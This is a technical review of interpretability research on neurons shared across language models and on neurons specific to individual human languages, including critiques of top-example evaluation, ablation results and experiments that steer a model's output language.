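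So GPT-5.4 does learn something about these neurons from their top images. But accurate predictions don't show that it correctly judges whether a neuron has one meaning. If a neuron responds to cats and to cars, a judge will predict well whether it identifies both or wrongly settles on a vague common property such as "shiny or furry surfaces". The team also didn't report accuracy separately for Rosetta Neurons and the rest, or for larger models.

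### How far top examples mislead

The judge's question is biased towards broad answers, because the judge must look for a feature present in all the top images, and a broader feature is always at least as likely to be present. The prompt also allows features that "may not be easily nameable". Dravid and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species.

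*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how serious this bias can be. In one example, a neuron that responds only to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanations "pet" and "animal" both fit all three activating pictures, so a score based only on those pictures gives both full marks. The overlap score from *Network Dissection* gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5.

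They turned this into a general test by taking the correct labels for a neuron's concept and adding an equal number of wrong ones at random. This makes the concept too broad, so a sound score should fall. Scores based only on top examples never fell. Correlation over all inputs fell for 99.9 per cent of neurons, but correlation over 25 top inputs and 25 random ones fell for only 60 per cent.

The random half doesn't help much because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in 500, and the test wrongly labels about one more in 500, then 25 random images will include a wrongly labelled one only about 5 per cent of the time. The check on GPT-5.4 has a similar design, with five top images and five from the bottom half, so it would seldom reveal that a description is too broad.

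A neuron's top examples can also leave out some of the concepts it responds to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that language-model neurons that stood out for one concept often responded to several, each in its own range of activation with little overlap. If a neuron's activation is typically around 5 on one topic and around 2 on another, its top examples will show only the first. Suppressing only the range for the target concept, instead of the whole neuron, reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes the same problem for features learned by a separate network, where a feature's description depends largely on which kind of activation reaches the top examples.

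Dravid and colleagues varied the number of images from 2 to 50. GPT-5.4 judged fewer neurons monosemantic when it saw more images. This is consistent with *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating a vision neuron's meanings, in which a larger set of top examples may capture more of the neuron's concepts. The gap between Rosetta Neurons and the others stayed about the same, which is reassuring. But even 50 images are only the top 0.1 per cent of the 50,000, so the check does not test moderate activations.

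Top examples may exaggerate the selectivity of Rosetta Neurons more than that of other neurons, which would bias the comparison. The strongest activations contribute most to a correlation, so the matching selects neurons whose activations agree in the same part of their range that the judge sees. A Rosetta Neuron could respond to one concept at its strongest activations and to several at moderate ones, and this method would still count it as monosemantic. The output weights don't have this problem and also show polarization, so the effect is probably real in language models. Its size in vision models is much less certain.

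Two papers describe better tests. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to split a neuron's activations into separate meanings and revise each explanation against the neuron's actual activations. This uncovered meanings that a single-pass description missed, and GPT-5.4 also gave its verdicts in a single pass. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) includes prompts that add weakly activating images, or versions of an image reconstructed with the feature turned down and up.

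Cost is no longer a good reason to rely on top examples either. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that paying people to check one explanation against every image in a dataset would cost about $600. Choosing the most informative images and correcting for raters' mistakes cut the cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720. Applying such a method to Rosetta Neurons and other neurons from the same layers would show whether the gap holds across the full range of activations.

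### A shift towards code and mathematics

If larger models have dedicated neurons for less common features, their Rosetta Neurons should include more specialists. To test this, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 text passages that most activated each Rosetta Neuron in Pythia and sorted them by source into code, mathematics, formal and scientific text, general prose, and conversation. They divided each category's share of these passages by its share of the tokens in the whole sample. Code makes up 12 per cent of the tokens, so if 24 per cent of a neuron's top passages were code, code would score 2 for that neuron.

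The scores for code and mathematics rose with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Every Pythia model trained on the same data, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code. As a control, the team repeated the measurement three times with 1,000 random non-Rosetta neurons, whose preferences stayed fairly stable across model sizes. Qwen2.5 gave similar results for both Rosetta and non-Rosetta neurons.

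The control makes this good evidence that the population of Rosetta Neurons changes with scale, but how it changes is less clear because the categories are crude. The "mathematics" category contains only DM Mathematics, a collection of exercises that makes up 3 per cent of the text. The formal and scientific category includes research papers from ArXiv and also StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming. The larger models may therefore have more shared neurons for the format of the DM Mathematics exercises, rather than for mathematics in general.

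The scores also pool all neurons. A rise in the code score could come from more neurons that respond only to code, or from many neurons that each have a few more code passages among their top 20. Only the first would mean individual neurons had become more specialized.

### Whether the network depends on shared neurons

A selective neuron isn't necessarily important. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2021) treated it as an open question whether networks need class-selective neurons at all. Answering that question requires an intervention because, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the examples that activate a neuron most strongly provide only correlational explanations.

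Dravid and colleagues ablated the 2,672 of Pythia-160M's 36,864 neurons that have a partner in the smallest GPT-2. Removing these Rosetta Neurons raised perplexity more than removing non-Rosetta neurons from the same layers.

Matching by layer matters because some layers are far more sensitive to ablation than others. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that ablating universal neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small did far more damage than ablating those in deeper layers. Without a matched control, a group with many first-layer neurons could look important just because of their layer.

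They also ablated the universal neurons and the other neurons separately within each layer, which controls for depth, and removing the universal ones consistently did more damage. Across the whole network, ablating all the universal neurons, about 5 per cent of the total, changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others had a minimal effect. The second result is hard to believe as described, because GPT-2 would have to work almost normally without 95 per cent of its feed-forward neurons. It would be more plausible if the control was a smaller sample of the other neurons, but the paper doesn't describe one. The Pythia experiment is therefore better evidence.

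This still doesn't explain why the Rosetta Neurons matter more. Large weights could be the reason, as with the universal neurons in GPT-2, and ruling that out would require a control matched for weight size as well as layer. Near-duplicates could have the opposite effect, making the shared features look less important than they are, because the matching may select one member of a group and leave the rest in place to compensate.

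The experiment also covers only one small model. In larger models, Rosetta Neurons make up a smaller share of the network and may account for a smaller share of its behavior.

### Filtering code with one neuron

The most practical test used a single neuron to pick out JavaScript from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages from public GitHub repositories. Each function is labelled with its language. The training set includes 58,025 JavaScript functions, or about 16 million tokens, which is 6 per cent of the total.

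Dravid and colleagues chose the neuron before they looked at this collection. A language model had labelled the Rosetta Neurons shared by Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, based on the Pile passages that activated them most. Among those labelled as related to JavaScript, they took the one with the highest average activation on its top 20 passages, after normalising. This neuron was in layer 16, and they used the same rule to choose a JavaScript neuron in that layer that had no partner.

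To filter the code, they averaged the neuron's activation over the tokens of each function and took the highest-scoring functions until they had 16 million tokens. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of the selection that is JavaScript with the share of the target JavaScript that was selected. Because the selection and the target were the same size, these two shares are nearly equal, and F1 is close to either one.

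| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.06 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 |
| DSIR | 0.83 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.98 |
| Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 |

DSIR is an established method that selects text whose short word sequences resemble those of a target sample. The Rosetta Neuron clearly outperformed DSIR and matched prompting at about twice the speed. The non-Rosetta neuron was barely better than chance. It responded to web programming more broadly, and two of the three functions the paper prints from its selection are in PHP.

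The team then tested whether the selected code was useful for training. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which had seen little code, on each selection and measured its perplexity on separate JavaScript functions. Perplexity fell from 6.73 to 3.59 with random code and 3.23 with the non-Rosetta neuron's selection. With the Rosetta Neuron's selection it fell to 3.02, almost the same as the 3.01 from the true JavaScript subset.

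However, perplexity is a weak test of selectivity. The non-Rosetta neuron's selection closed 62 per cent of the perplexity gap between random code and the true subset, even though about nine-tenths of it wasn't JavaScript. Code in similar languages evidently helps a great deal, so F1 is a better measure of a neuron's selectivity.

The experiment shows that a shared neuron can be extremely specific, and that its specificity carries over from the Pile to a new collection. It's much weaker evidence that shared neurons are generally more specific than others, because it compares one neuron of each kind in one domain. The non-Rosetta neuron also had to come from layer 16, where the best Rosetta candidate was, so there may be a more specific non-Rosetta neuron in another layer. A fairer comparison would choose the best neuron of each kind from the whole network and repeat this for many domains,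 including some without such distinctive syntax.

Someone who only wants to filter code can use prompting, which is just as accurate as the neuron and doesn't require matching two large models first. The neuron is faster, which matters mainly for very large collections.

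## Finding neurons that respond to one language

Dravid's team needed two models to find their JavaScript neuron, but researchers can find neurons for human languages with one multilingual model by running text in each language through it and recording which neurons become active. The hard part is deciding what counts as responding mainly to one language. Tang and colleagues proposed a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), and other teams soon published quite different definitions. The results depend heavily on the definition. English has far fewer neurons than any other language under LAPE, but an unusually large number under a definition based on how much each neuron changes its layer's output.

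### How LAPE works

Tang's team mainly studied base models, since further training could complicate the results. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through the model. For each neuron $j$ and language $k$ they calculated the activation probability $p_j^k$, which is the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. (In gated models this depends on the gate value alone.) They then divided each neuron's probabilities by their sum and took the entropy of the result:

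$$q_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_m p_j^m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \ln q_j^k$$

A neuron that is active in only one language scores 0. The score is highest when a neuron is equally active in every language. With seven languages, this maximum is $\ln 7$, or about 1.95 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). A neuron that is equally active in two languages and inactive in the others scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

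Tang's team selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest scores among those whose activation probability exceeds a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, which is 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. Three invented neurons show how the score and the threshold work together. The columns are English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese.

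| Neuron | en | zh | fr | es | vi | id | ja | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| C | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A's probabilities already add up to 1, so dividing by the sum changes nothing. Chinese contributes $0.60 \times \ln(1/0.60) = 0.307$ to the entropy, Japanese 0.356, and the other five languages together 0.445. A little background activity in many languages therefore raises the score quite a lot. Neuron B has the maximum score, and would have the same score if it were active on 1 per cent of tokens in every language, because the division discards the overall level of activity.

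Neuron C has the lowest possible score, but it's active on only one Chinese token in 250. It might respond to a single rare character. The threshold removes it because its activation rate of 0.004 is far below 0.515. Neuron A passes with a rate of 0.60 on Chinese. The threshold also determines which languages a neuron is labeled with. Neuron A counts as a Chinese neuron but not as a Japanese one, because its rate of 0.28 on Japanese is too low. A neuron that exceeds the threshold in several languages is labeled with all of them.

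Tang and colleagues describe the 1 per cent selection before the threshold, but they must have applied the threshold first. One per cent of the 2.29 million neurons in LLaMA-2 70B is 22,900, and they report about 23,000 language-specific neurons, so the threshold can't have removed any afterwards. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, also applied it first when they used LAPE on newer models. The method would therefore select about 1 per cent of any model's neurons, however weakly they favoured one language, so only how these neurons divide between languages and layers is informative.

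A threshold of 0.515 also means that a neuron must be active on more than half of all tokens in a language. LAPE therefore finds neurons that respond to a language as a whole, and excludes any that respond only to one French word or to the French subjunctive.

The score also depends on which languages the researchers include, as Tang's team acknowledge. A neuron that is equally active on French and Spanish, and inactive on the other languages, scores 0.69. Without Spanish, the same neuron would score 0 and appear to respond only to French.

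### How many neurons each language has

Tang's team compared LLaMA-2, which Meta trained mostly on English, with BLOOM, an open model trained on a more balanced mix of languages. The BLOOM totals below are sums of the paper's counts for each layer.

| Language | Share of LLaMA-2's training text | Neurons in LLaMA-2 70B | Share of BLOOM's training text | Neurons in BLOOM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
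| English | 89.70% | 836 | 33.68% | 445 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 5,153 | 18.13% | 653 |
| French | 0.16% | 6,082 | 14.46% | 680 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 6,154 | 12.16% | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 4,980 | 3.04% | 551 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6,106 | 1.39% | 2,823 |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 5,216 | 0.00% | not tested |

The neuron counts for each language in the LLaMA-2 column add up to about 34,500, an average of 1.5 languages per selected neuron, so languages often share neurons. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of theirs, which the team attributes to the characters the two languages have in common.

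Only 836 neurons in LLaMA-2 are specific to English. Tang's team suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own because the model aligns other languages with it. To test this, they took the model's internal vectors for translated texts, subtracted each language's average vector and added the average vector of a target language. They then measured how similar the translations' vectors had become. In LLaMA-2 70B, similarity was clearly highest when the target was English, whereas in BLOOM it was high for several target languages, including English and Chinese.

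LLaMA-2 could still use many neurons for English, because LAPE counts only neurons that are largely exclusive to one language. If the model processes French partly by relating it to English, many of the neurons it uses for English will also be active on French, and their entropy will be too high for LAPE to count them. The BLOOM figures fit this explanation fairly well. English makes up only a third of BLOOM's training text, and its neuron count is much closer to those of most other languages. Indonesian has the least training text of the six languages and by far the most neurons. But Vietnamese has fewer neurons than French despite having much less text, so the amount of training data can't be the only factor.

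Gurgurov's team found a similar pattern in 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, English has the fewest neurons, 61, followed by French with 269. Chinese has 681, Hindi 781 and Tibetan 1,492. The team suggests that complex scripts need more dedicated neurons. The choice of languages may also explain part of the difference. Tibetan is the only language in the set with its script, so a neuron for that script will be active on little else and get a low score. Swedish has close relatives in the set and shares well over half of its neurons (290) with Danish. A neuron that is equally active on Swedish, Danish and Norwegian scores 1.10, so it's less likely to be among the lowest 1 per cent.

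### Which layers contain them

LLaMA-2 70B has 80 layers. The second layer has about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have over 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues describe this distribution as a skewed U. These figures count a neuron once for every language it belongs to.

Their detailed counts also show a smaller rise around layer 60, to roughly 750 neurons per layer. Most of these are for French, Spanish and Indonesian, while Chinese and Japanese have fewer than 60 each. In the last two layers, Chinese and Japanese have 400 to 480 neurons each, while the other languages except English have about 180 to 260 each. If the last layers select the output tokens, this somewhat supports the idea that a shared script explains the overlap between Chinese and Japanese.

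To explain the U shape, the team translated a set of questions into all the languages and compared the model's sentence vectors for the translations at each layer. The vectors' similarity rises quickly in the early layers, peaks, and then falls towards the end, so it is high where language-specific neurons are scarce. The team concludes that the early layers need these neurons to bring different languages into a shared representation, and that the late layers need them to turn that representation back into words of a particular language.

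Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They converted the vectors at each layer of two models into the nearest tokens of the vocabulary. For non-English questions, these tokens were mostly non-English in the early layers, mostly English in the middle and mostly non-English again at the end. They propose that the model first interprets the question, then works on it in English, and finally answers in the original language.

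The explanation for the late neurons is convincing, but the one for the early neurons has a problem, because some models have few of them. In BLOOM, the first 15 of 30 layers have only 27 language-specific neurons between them, and the last five have about nine-tenths of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found that most are in layers 17 to 28 of 32. Yet in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) found that LLaMA3-8B, a model of the same generation, gives translations similar representations in its middle layers. A model can evidently reach a shared representation without many early neurons that LAPE would select.

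Tokenizers may be part of the reason. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Llama 3.1 and 250,000 for BLOOM. LLaMA-2 therefore splits more non-English text into small fragments, and some of its early neurons may help reassemble them. None of these papers tests this guess.

### Simpler scores

Tang's team compared LAPE with random selection and three other scores. One of these scores selects every neuron active on more than 95 per cent of a language's tokens. It doesn't compare languages, so a neuron active on 96 per cent of tokens in all seven languages would count as specific to each.

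Another score keeps the entropy but replaces the activation probability with the average activation. A few very large values can strongly affect an average. If a neuron has an activation of 0.1 on most tokens in every language, but 50 on one Spanish token in a hundred, its average is about 0.6 for Spanish and 0.1 for the other languages. The neuron would appear to favour Spanish in general.

The last alternative uses weights instead of activations. The team trained a separate copy of the model on 52,000 instructions in each language, and looked for weights that changed little for one or two languages and much more for the others. The team presumably reasoned that a weight already suited to a language needs little adjustment. This method takes a lot of compute because every language requires its own training run. When the team zeroed the units each method had selected, only zeroing LAPE's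 units mainly affected the intended language.

### Neurons as language classifiers

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) measured how well each neuron identifies a language. They used 500 texts each in English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For every neuron, they averaged the activation over the tokens of each text and ranked the 3,000 texts by this average. If a neuron identifies French well, the French texts should rank at the top.

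They scored the ranking by its average precision. To compute this, they took the share of texts up to and including each French text that were French, then averaged these shares. For example, if there were only two French texts and they came first and third, the shares would be 1 and 2/3, and the average would be 0.83. A neuron scores 1 if all the French texts come first. A neuron whose activation is unrelated to language scores about 0.17, because one text in six is French.

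For each language, the team kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. A neuron whose activation is lower on every French text than on any other text scores about 0.09, yet it identifies French perfectly. LAPE would miss this neuron because its entropy is high. If it is equally active on the other five languages and inactive on French, its entropy is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six languages.

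Kojima and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons of different languages. In the smallest version of XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, no two languages share more than 5 per cent of their 2,000 neurons. Overlap is a little higher in the smallest BLOOM, where Spanish and French share 168 neurons, or 8.4 per cent. The method partly explains the low figures. A neuron that responds equally to French and Spanish scores only about 0.5 for either language, because Spanish texts fill half the top places in the French ranking. Under LAPE, the same neuron scores 0.69, which is low enough to make it a strong candidate.

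In LLaMA-2 7B, the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlap more than those for other pairs, as Tang's team also found. In the smallest BLOOM model, however, the two languages share only five neurons, so shared characters alone aren't enough to produce shared neurons. BLOOM's developers didn't deliberately include Japanese in its training data, so the model may never have learned to treat the two scripts alike.

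This method assigns exactly 2,000 neurons to each language, so it can't show that one language has more than another. It also counts different units from Tang's method. Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, while Tang's team counts 352,000. The larger figure matches the number of outputs of all the weight matrices in the model, including those in the attention layers, so many of these units aren't feed-forward neurons.

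Most of the selected neurons are in the first and last few layers, as in LLaMA-2 under LAPE. The same is true for most languages in BLOOM, although LAPE finds almost nothing in BLOOM's early layers. The two papers use BLOOM models of different sizes, so the comparison isn't exact. The difference could also come from the attention units, or from neurons that are least active on their own language.

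### Neurons that change the layer's output

An active neuron may contribute very little if its output weights are small. Zhao's team therefore measured how much a layer's output changes without the neuron. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's input for a document $c$, $T(\mathbf{h})$ its output and $T_{\setminus j}(\mathbf{h})$ its output with neuron $j$ set to zero, the neuron's importance is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(j \mid c) = \big\lVert T_{\setminus j}(\mathbf{h}) - T(\mathbf{h}) \big\rVert_2$$

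A neuron is specific to a language if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every document in that language.

One run of the model is enough to calculate the importance of every feed-forward neuron, whereas removing them one at a time would take far too long. Setting a neuron to zero removes exactly its activation times its output weights, so its importance at a single token is $|a_j|\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{out}}^j\rVert$. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and output weights of length 0.1 has an importance of 0.3, while one with an activation of 0.5 and output weights of length 4 has an importance of 2. LAPE would count both simply as active.

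The method also covers the attention layers, where removing part of a query or key changes the attention weights less directly. For these layers, it approximates importance by how much those weights change.

This is closer to a causal measure than LAPE, although it doesn't account for how later layers process the change. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on LLaMA-2, and to the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B. It selected about 0.13 per cent of neurons, and removing them severely damaged the models' summaries in the corresponding languages.

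The main weakness is that the definition doesn't compare languages. A neuron that is important for every document in every language counts as specific to all of them, and about 0.02 per cent of the neurons in Mistral qualify for every language tested. This explains why the results for English differ so much from Tang's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that English has many neurons, because the other languages' neurons cover only a small part of the English set. LAPE finds few because it requires that the neurons rarely activate on other languages. The two findings are compatible, since a model can use many neurons for English but only a few exclusively for English.

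The team used 180,000 English documents but only 20,000 to 50,000 for each of the other languages. A neuron fails the test if it falls below the threshold on a single document, so the test was stricter for English. With equal samples, the number of English neurons might have been even higher.

The distribution across layers also differs. In Mistral, the number of language-specific attention units drops in the middle layers, but the number of feed-forward units stays roughly constant, unlike the U shape that Tang's team found among feed-forward neurons in LLaMA-2. The two studies used different models and also measured different things, since the middle layers can contain many neurons that matter for French even if few are active only on French.

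### Neurons that move text into and out of a shared representation

None of these methods shows what a language-specific neuron does. Tezuka and Inoue propose that some neurons move the model's internal vectors from a region specific to one language into a region that all languages share, and that others move them back out. They call both kinds transfer neurons.

They studied LLaMA3-8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, using English, Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. To locate the region for a language, they averaged the last-token vectors of about 1,000 sentences at each layer. For the shared region, they averaged the vectors of English sentences and their translations, because they assumed the shared representation is close to English.

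A neuron's score measures how far its contribution turns the vector towards the target. If $\mathbf{x}_s$ is the vector for sentence $s$ just before the feed-forward step and $\mathbf{c}$ is the centre of the target region, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\Big[\cos\big(\mathbf{x}_s + a_{j,s}\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{out}}^j,\ \mathbf{c}\big) - \cos\big(\mathbf{x}_s,\ \mathbf{c}\big)\Big]$$

For example, if $\mathbf{x}_s$ is (1, 0) and the target is (1, 1), their cosine is 0.71. A neuron that adds (0, 0.5) raises the cosine to 0.95, so it scores 0.24 on this sentence. In a gated layer, the activation is the full product, so a neuron can't score highly just because its gate is open.

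Tezuka and Inoue searched layers 1 to 20 for inward neurons, which move vectors towards the shared region, and layers 21 to 32 for outward neurons, which move vectors towards the region for one language. They kept the best 1,000 of each kind for each language. Each set of 1,000 is about 0.2 per cent of the model's neurons.

They then measured how much of the variance in each neuron's activation is explained by whether the sentence is in the target language. Gurnee and colleagues used the same measure in their automatic tests. For the outward neurons in LLaMA3-8B, the average explained variance was between 0.16 and 0.25, and for the ten best Korean ones it was 0.76. For the inward neurons it was 0.03 to 0.05, except in Japanese, where it was 0.16.

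Tezuka and Inoue explain the difference by the direction of movement. Inward neurons all lead to the same place, so different languages can use the same ones, whereas outward neurons have a separate destination for each language. Dutch and Italian share about 857 of their 1,000 inward neurons, an overlap of 0.75, measured as the number shared divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. They share about 675 outward neurons, an overlap of 0.51.

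If this is right, it explains the missing early neurons in BLOOM and Llama 3.1. Early layers can bring languages together using neurons that many languages share, which LAPE would never select. But the evidence on early layers is mixed. Tezuka and Inoue used explained variance to search LLaMA3-8B for language-specific neurons and found them in both the early and late layers. Gurgurov's team used LAPE and found few early ones in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Explained variance also selects neurons that are active in every language but more strongly in one, which could account for the difference.

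To test whether the inward neurons cause the movement, the researchers set the top 1,000 to zero and ran new sentences through the model. Normally, the vectors of an English sentence and its translation are much more similar in the middle layers than those of two unrelated sentences. With these neurons set to zero, much of this difference disappeared. Setting 1,000 random neurons in the same layers to zero had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the inward neurons help align translations.

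A second experiment fits the hypothesis less well. The researchers removed the same neurons from LLaMA3-8B and tested it on factual questions it had originally answered fairly well. Its score, based on how many words matched the correct answer, fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and to 0.23 in Dutch. In Japanese it fell only from 0.66 to 0.51, and in Korean from 0.64 to 0.58.

One would expect the opposite, because Dutch and Italian sentences start out closest to English in this model, so they have the least distance to move and should depend least on inward neurons. Perhaps the neurons that Dutch and Italian share are important for processing any text in the Latin alphabet, including English. A simple test would be to remove the same neurons while the model answers English questions.

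## Switching language neurons off and turning them up

Tang and colleagues set the neurons that LAPE had selected to zero to see what the model lost, and raised their activations to make the model answer in a particular language. Later teams repeated both experiments on newer models and asked whether turning up a language's neurons also improves performance on tasks in that language. Adjusting these neurons gives control over which language a model writes in, but there is little sign that it improves task performance.

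### Removing a language's neurons

Tang's team measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, taken from after September 2022 so that the models wouldn't have trained on it. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, zeroing one language's neurons raised perplexity mainly in that language. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 showed the same pattern. Most exceptions involved related languages. Removing Chinese neurons affected Japanese and vice versa, and removing more and more French neurons from LLaMA-2 70B also harmed its Spanish.

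The damage spread further when the model had to write. The team asked LLaMA-2 70B open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored its answers from 1 to 10. Each row below shows the scores after zeroing one set of neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 2.86 | 3.70 | 4.16 |
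| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 | 2.99 | 3.53 | 4.42 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 | 2.76 | 3.01 | 3.59 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 | 2.56 | 3.14 | 3.34 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| Vietnamese | 3.19 | 2.49 | 3.93 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.59 |
| Indonesian | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 3.21 | 2.84 |

Every language scores lowest without its own neurons. Switching off a language's neurons lowers its own score by 1.39 points on average, but it also lowers the other languages' scores by an average of 0.63. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowers French from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as far as switching off the French neurons (2.50). Switching off random neurons moves individual scores by up to 0.26 in either direction and hardly changes the average, so the losses in other languages depend on which neurons are switched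 off.

Shared neurons can explain much of the link between French and Spanish. It's less clear why removing Vietnamese neurons lowers the Spanish score by 1.02 points, slightly more than the 0.96-point drop in Vietnamese. Part of the reason may be that writing is a harsher test than perplexity. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text. When it writes an answer, it continues from its own output, so one early mistake can spoil the rest. The experiment also has no English questions, so we can't tell how much of the damage is to the model's general writing ability.

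In one example, the team removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked the model in Simplified Chinese what it's like to reach the summit of Everest. The model answered in Traditional characters, added a sentence in English and put Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's name. Its answer was still about standing on the summit, so it had interpreted the question correctly.

### Steering towards the expected language

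LLaMA-2 70B often answers in the wrong language. Only 40 per cent of its answers to Indonesian questions were in Indonesian. Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the expected language's neurons to their average on text in that language, and the Indonesian share rose to 99 per cent. The Vietnamese share rose from 60 to 97 per cent, and the other four languages reached at least 90 per cent.

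The effect on answer quality was much smaller. The scores GPT-4 gave the answers rose in five languages, most in Spanish (from 3.51 to 4.02), and fell in Vietnamese (from 3.70 to 3.57). The paper calls the improvement remarkable, but removing random neurons moved scores by up to 0.26, and only the Spanish gain is clearly larger than that.

In Indonesian, the score rose only from 4.16 to 4.28, although more than twice as many answers were in the right language. Either GPT-4 barely penalised answers in the wrong language, or the new Indonesian answers were worse in other ways than those they replaced.

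The team also zeroed the Spanish neurons and turned up the Chinese ones while the model answered a Spanish question about time management. The model answered in fluent Chinese, apart from the first word, the English "Time".

### Adding activations instead of replacing them

Setting a neuron to a fixed value erases differences in its response to different inputs. For example, a Hindi neuron might have an average activation of 2 on Hindi text, but 1.5 on one sentence and 2.5 on another. Replacing its activation with the average makes it 2 on both sentences. Adding the average instead gives 3.5 and 4.5, which preserves the difference but pushes a neuron that was already active well above its usual level.

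Gurgurov and colleagues compared the two methods in Llama-3.1-8B. They translated six short questions, such as "What is your name?", into 21 languages and tried to make the model answer each one in a language other than the question's. In some runs they also zeroed the neurons for the question's language. They also tested DiffMean, a common steering method that uses the difference between the average activation in the target language and the average in the other 20. The table shows how often a language-identification program identified the answer as in the target language.

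| Method | Target language turned up | Question's language also zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Addition | 43.3% | 55.4% |

These results use the 5 per cent of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores. With only the lowest 1 per cent, addition combined with zeroing still succeeded 42.3 per cent of the time, so the most selective neurons account for most of the effect.

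The 55 per cent success rate is an average across languages, and results varied widely. The model was fairly easy to force into answering in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and German, while languages with less training data gave inconsistent results. The rate measures only the language of the forced answers, and the team acknowledges that their quality needs more study.

In the paper's examples, the content of the replies seems to have changed to match the new language. Asked in Russian where it was from, the model replied in German that it came from Germany. Asked in French for its name, it gave a Korean name in Korean. These replies are sensible, but they probably aren't translations of what the model would have said without steering.

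### A weaker measure of steering

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report a success rate of over 90 per cent, which sounds far better. They studied 18 languages in six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and tested steering on the smallest model of each family. They gave the model an incomplete factual sentence in one language and compared the probabilities of the correct answer in that language and in the target language. An intervention succeeded if it raised

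$$\log p(\text{answer in target language}) - \log p(\text{answer in original language})$$

by any amount. If the probability of the answer in the target language rises from 0.001 to 0.002 while the original answer stays at 0.6, this counts as a success, even though the model would still give the original answer. The 90 per cent therefore isn't comparable with the 55 per cent in Llama-3.1.

The best methods set each neuron to its median or its highest average activation over sentences in the target language, with no significant difference between the two. Both worked much better than setting the neuron to its highest activation on the test sentence itself. This makes sense because a Tamil neuron may barely activate on any word of an Indonesian sentence, so even its highest value there can be very low.

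### Zero doesn't always switch a neuron off

In the same study, setting the English neurons to zero on Indonesian sentences counterintuitively moved 84 to 100 per cent of the items towards English, depending on the model. Setting the Tamil neurons to zero moved none towards Tamil.

Gated layers may explain this. When a neuron's gate is closed, its value is usually slightly below zero, so setting an inactive neuron to zero turns it up a little. English neurons are mostly inactive on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero could push the model slightly towards English. A Tamil answer probably takes many more tokens, on which the Tamil neurons would normally be active, so setting those neurons to zero turns them down. Setting neurons to zero is less of a problem in Tang and colleagues' ablations, because the neurons that LAPE selects are above zero on more than half of the tokens in their own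 language.

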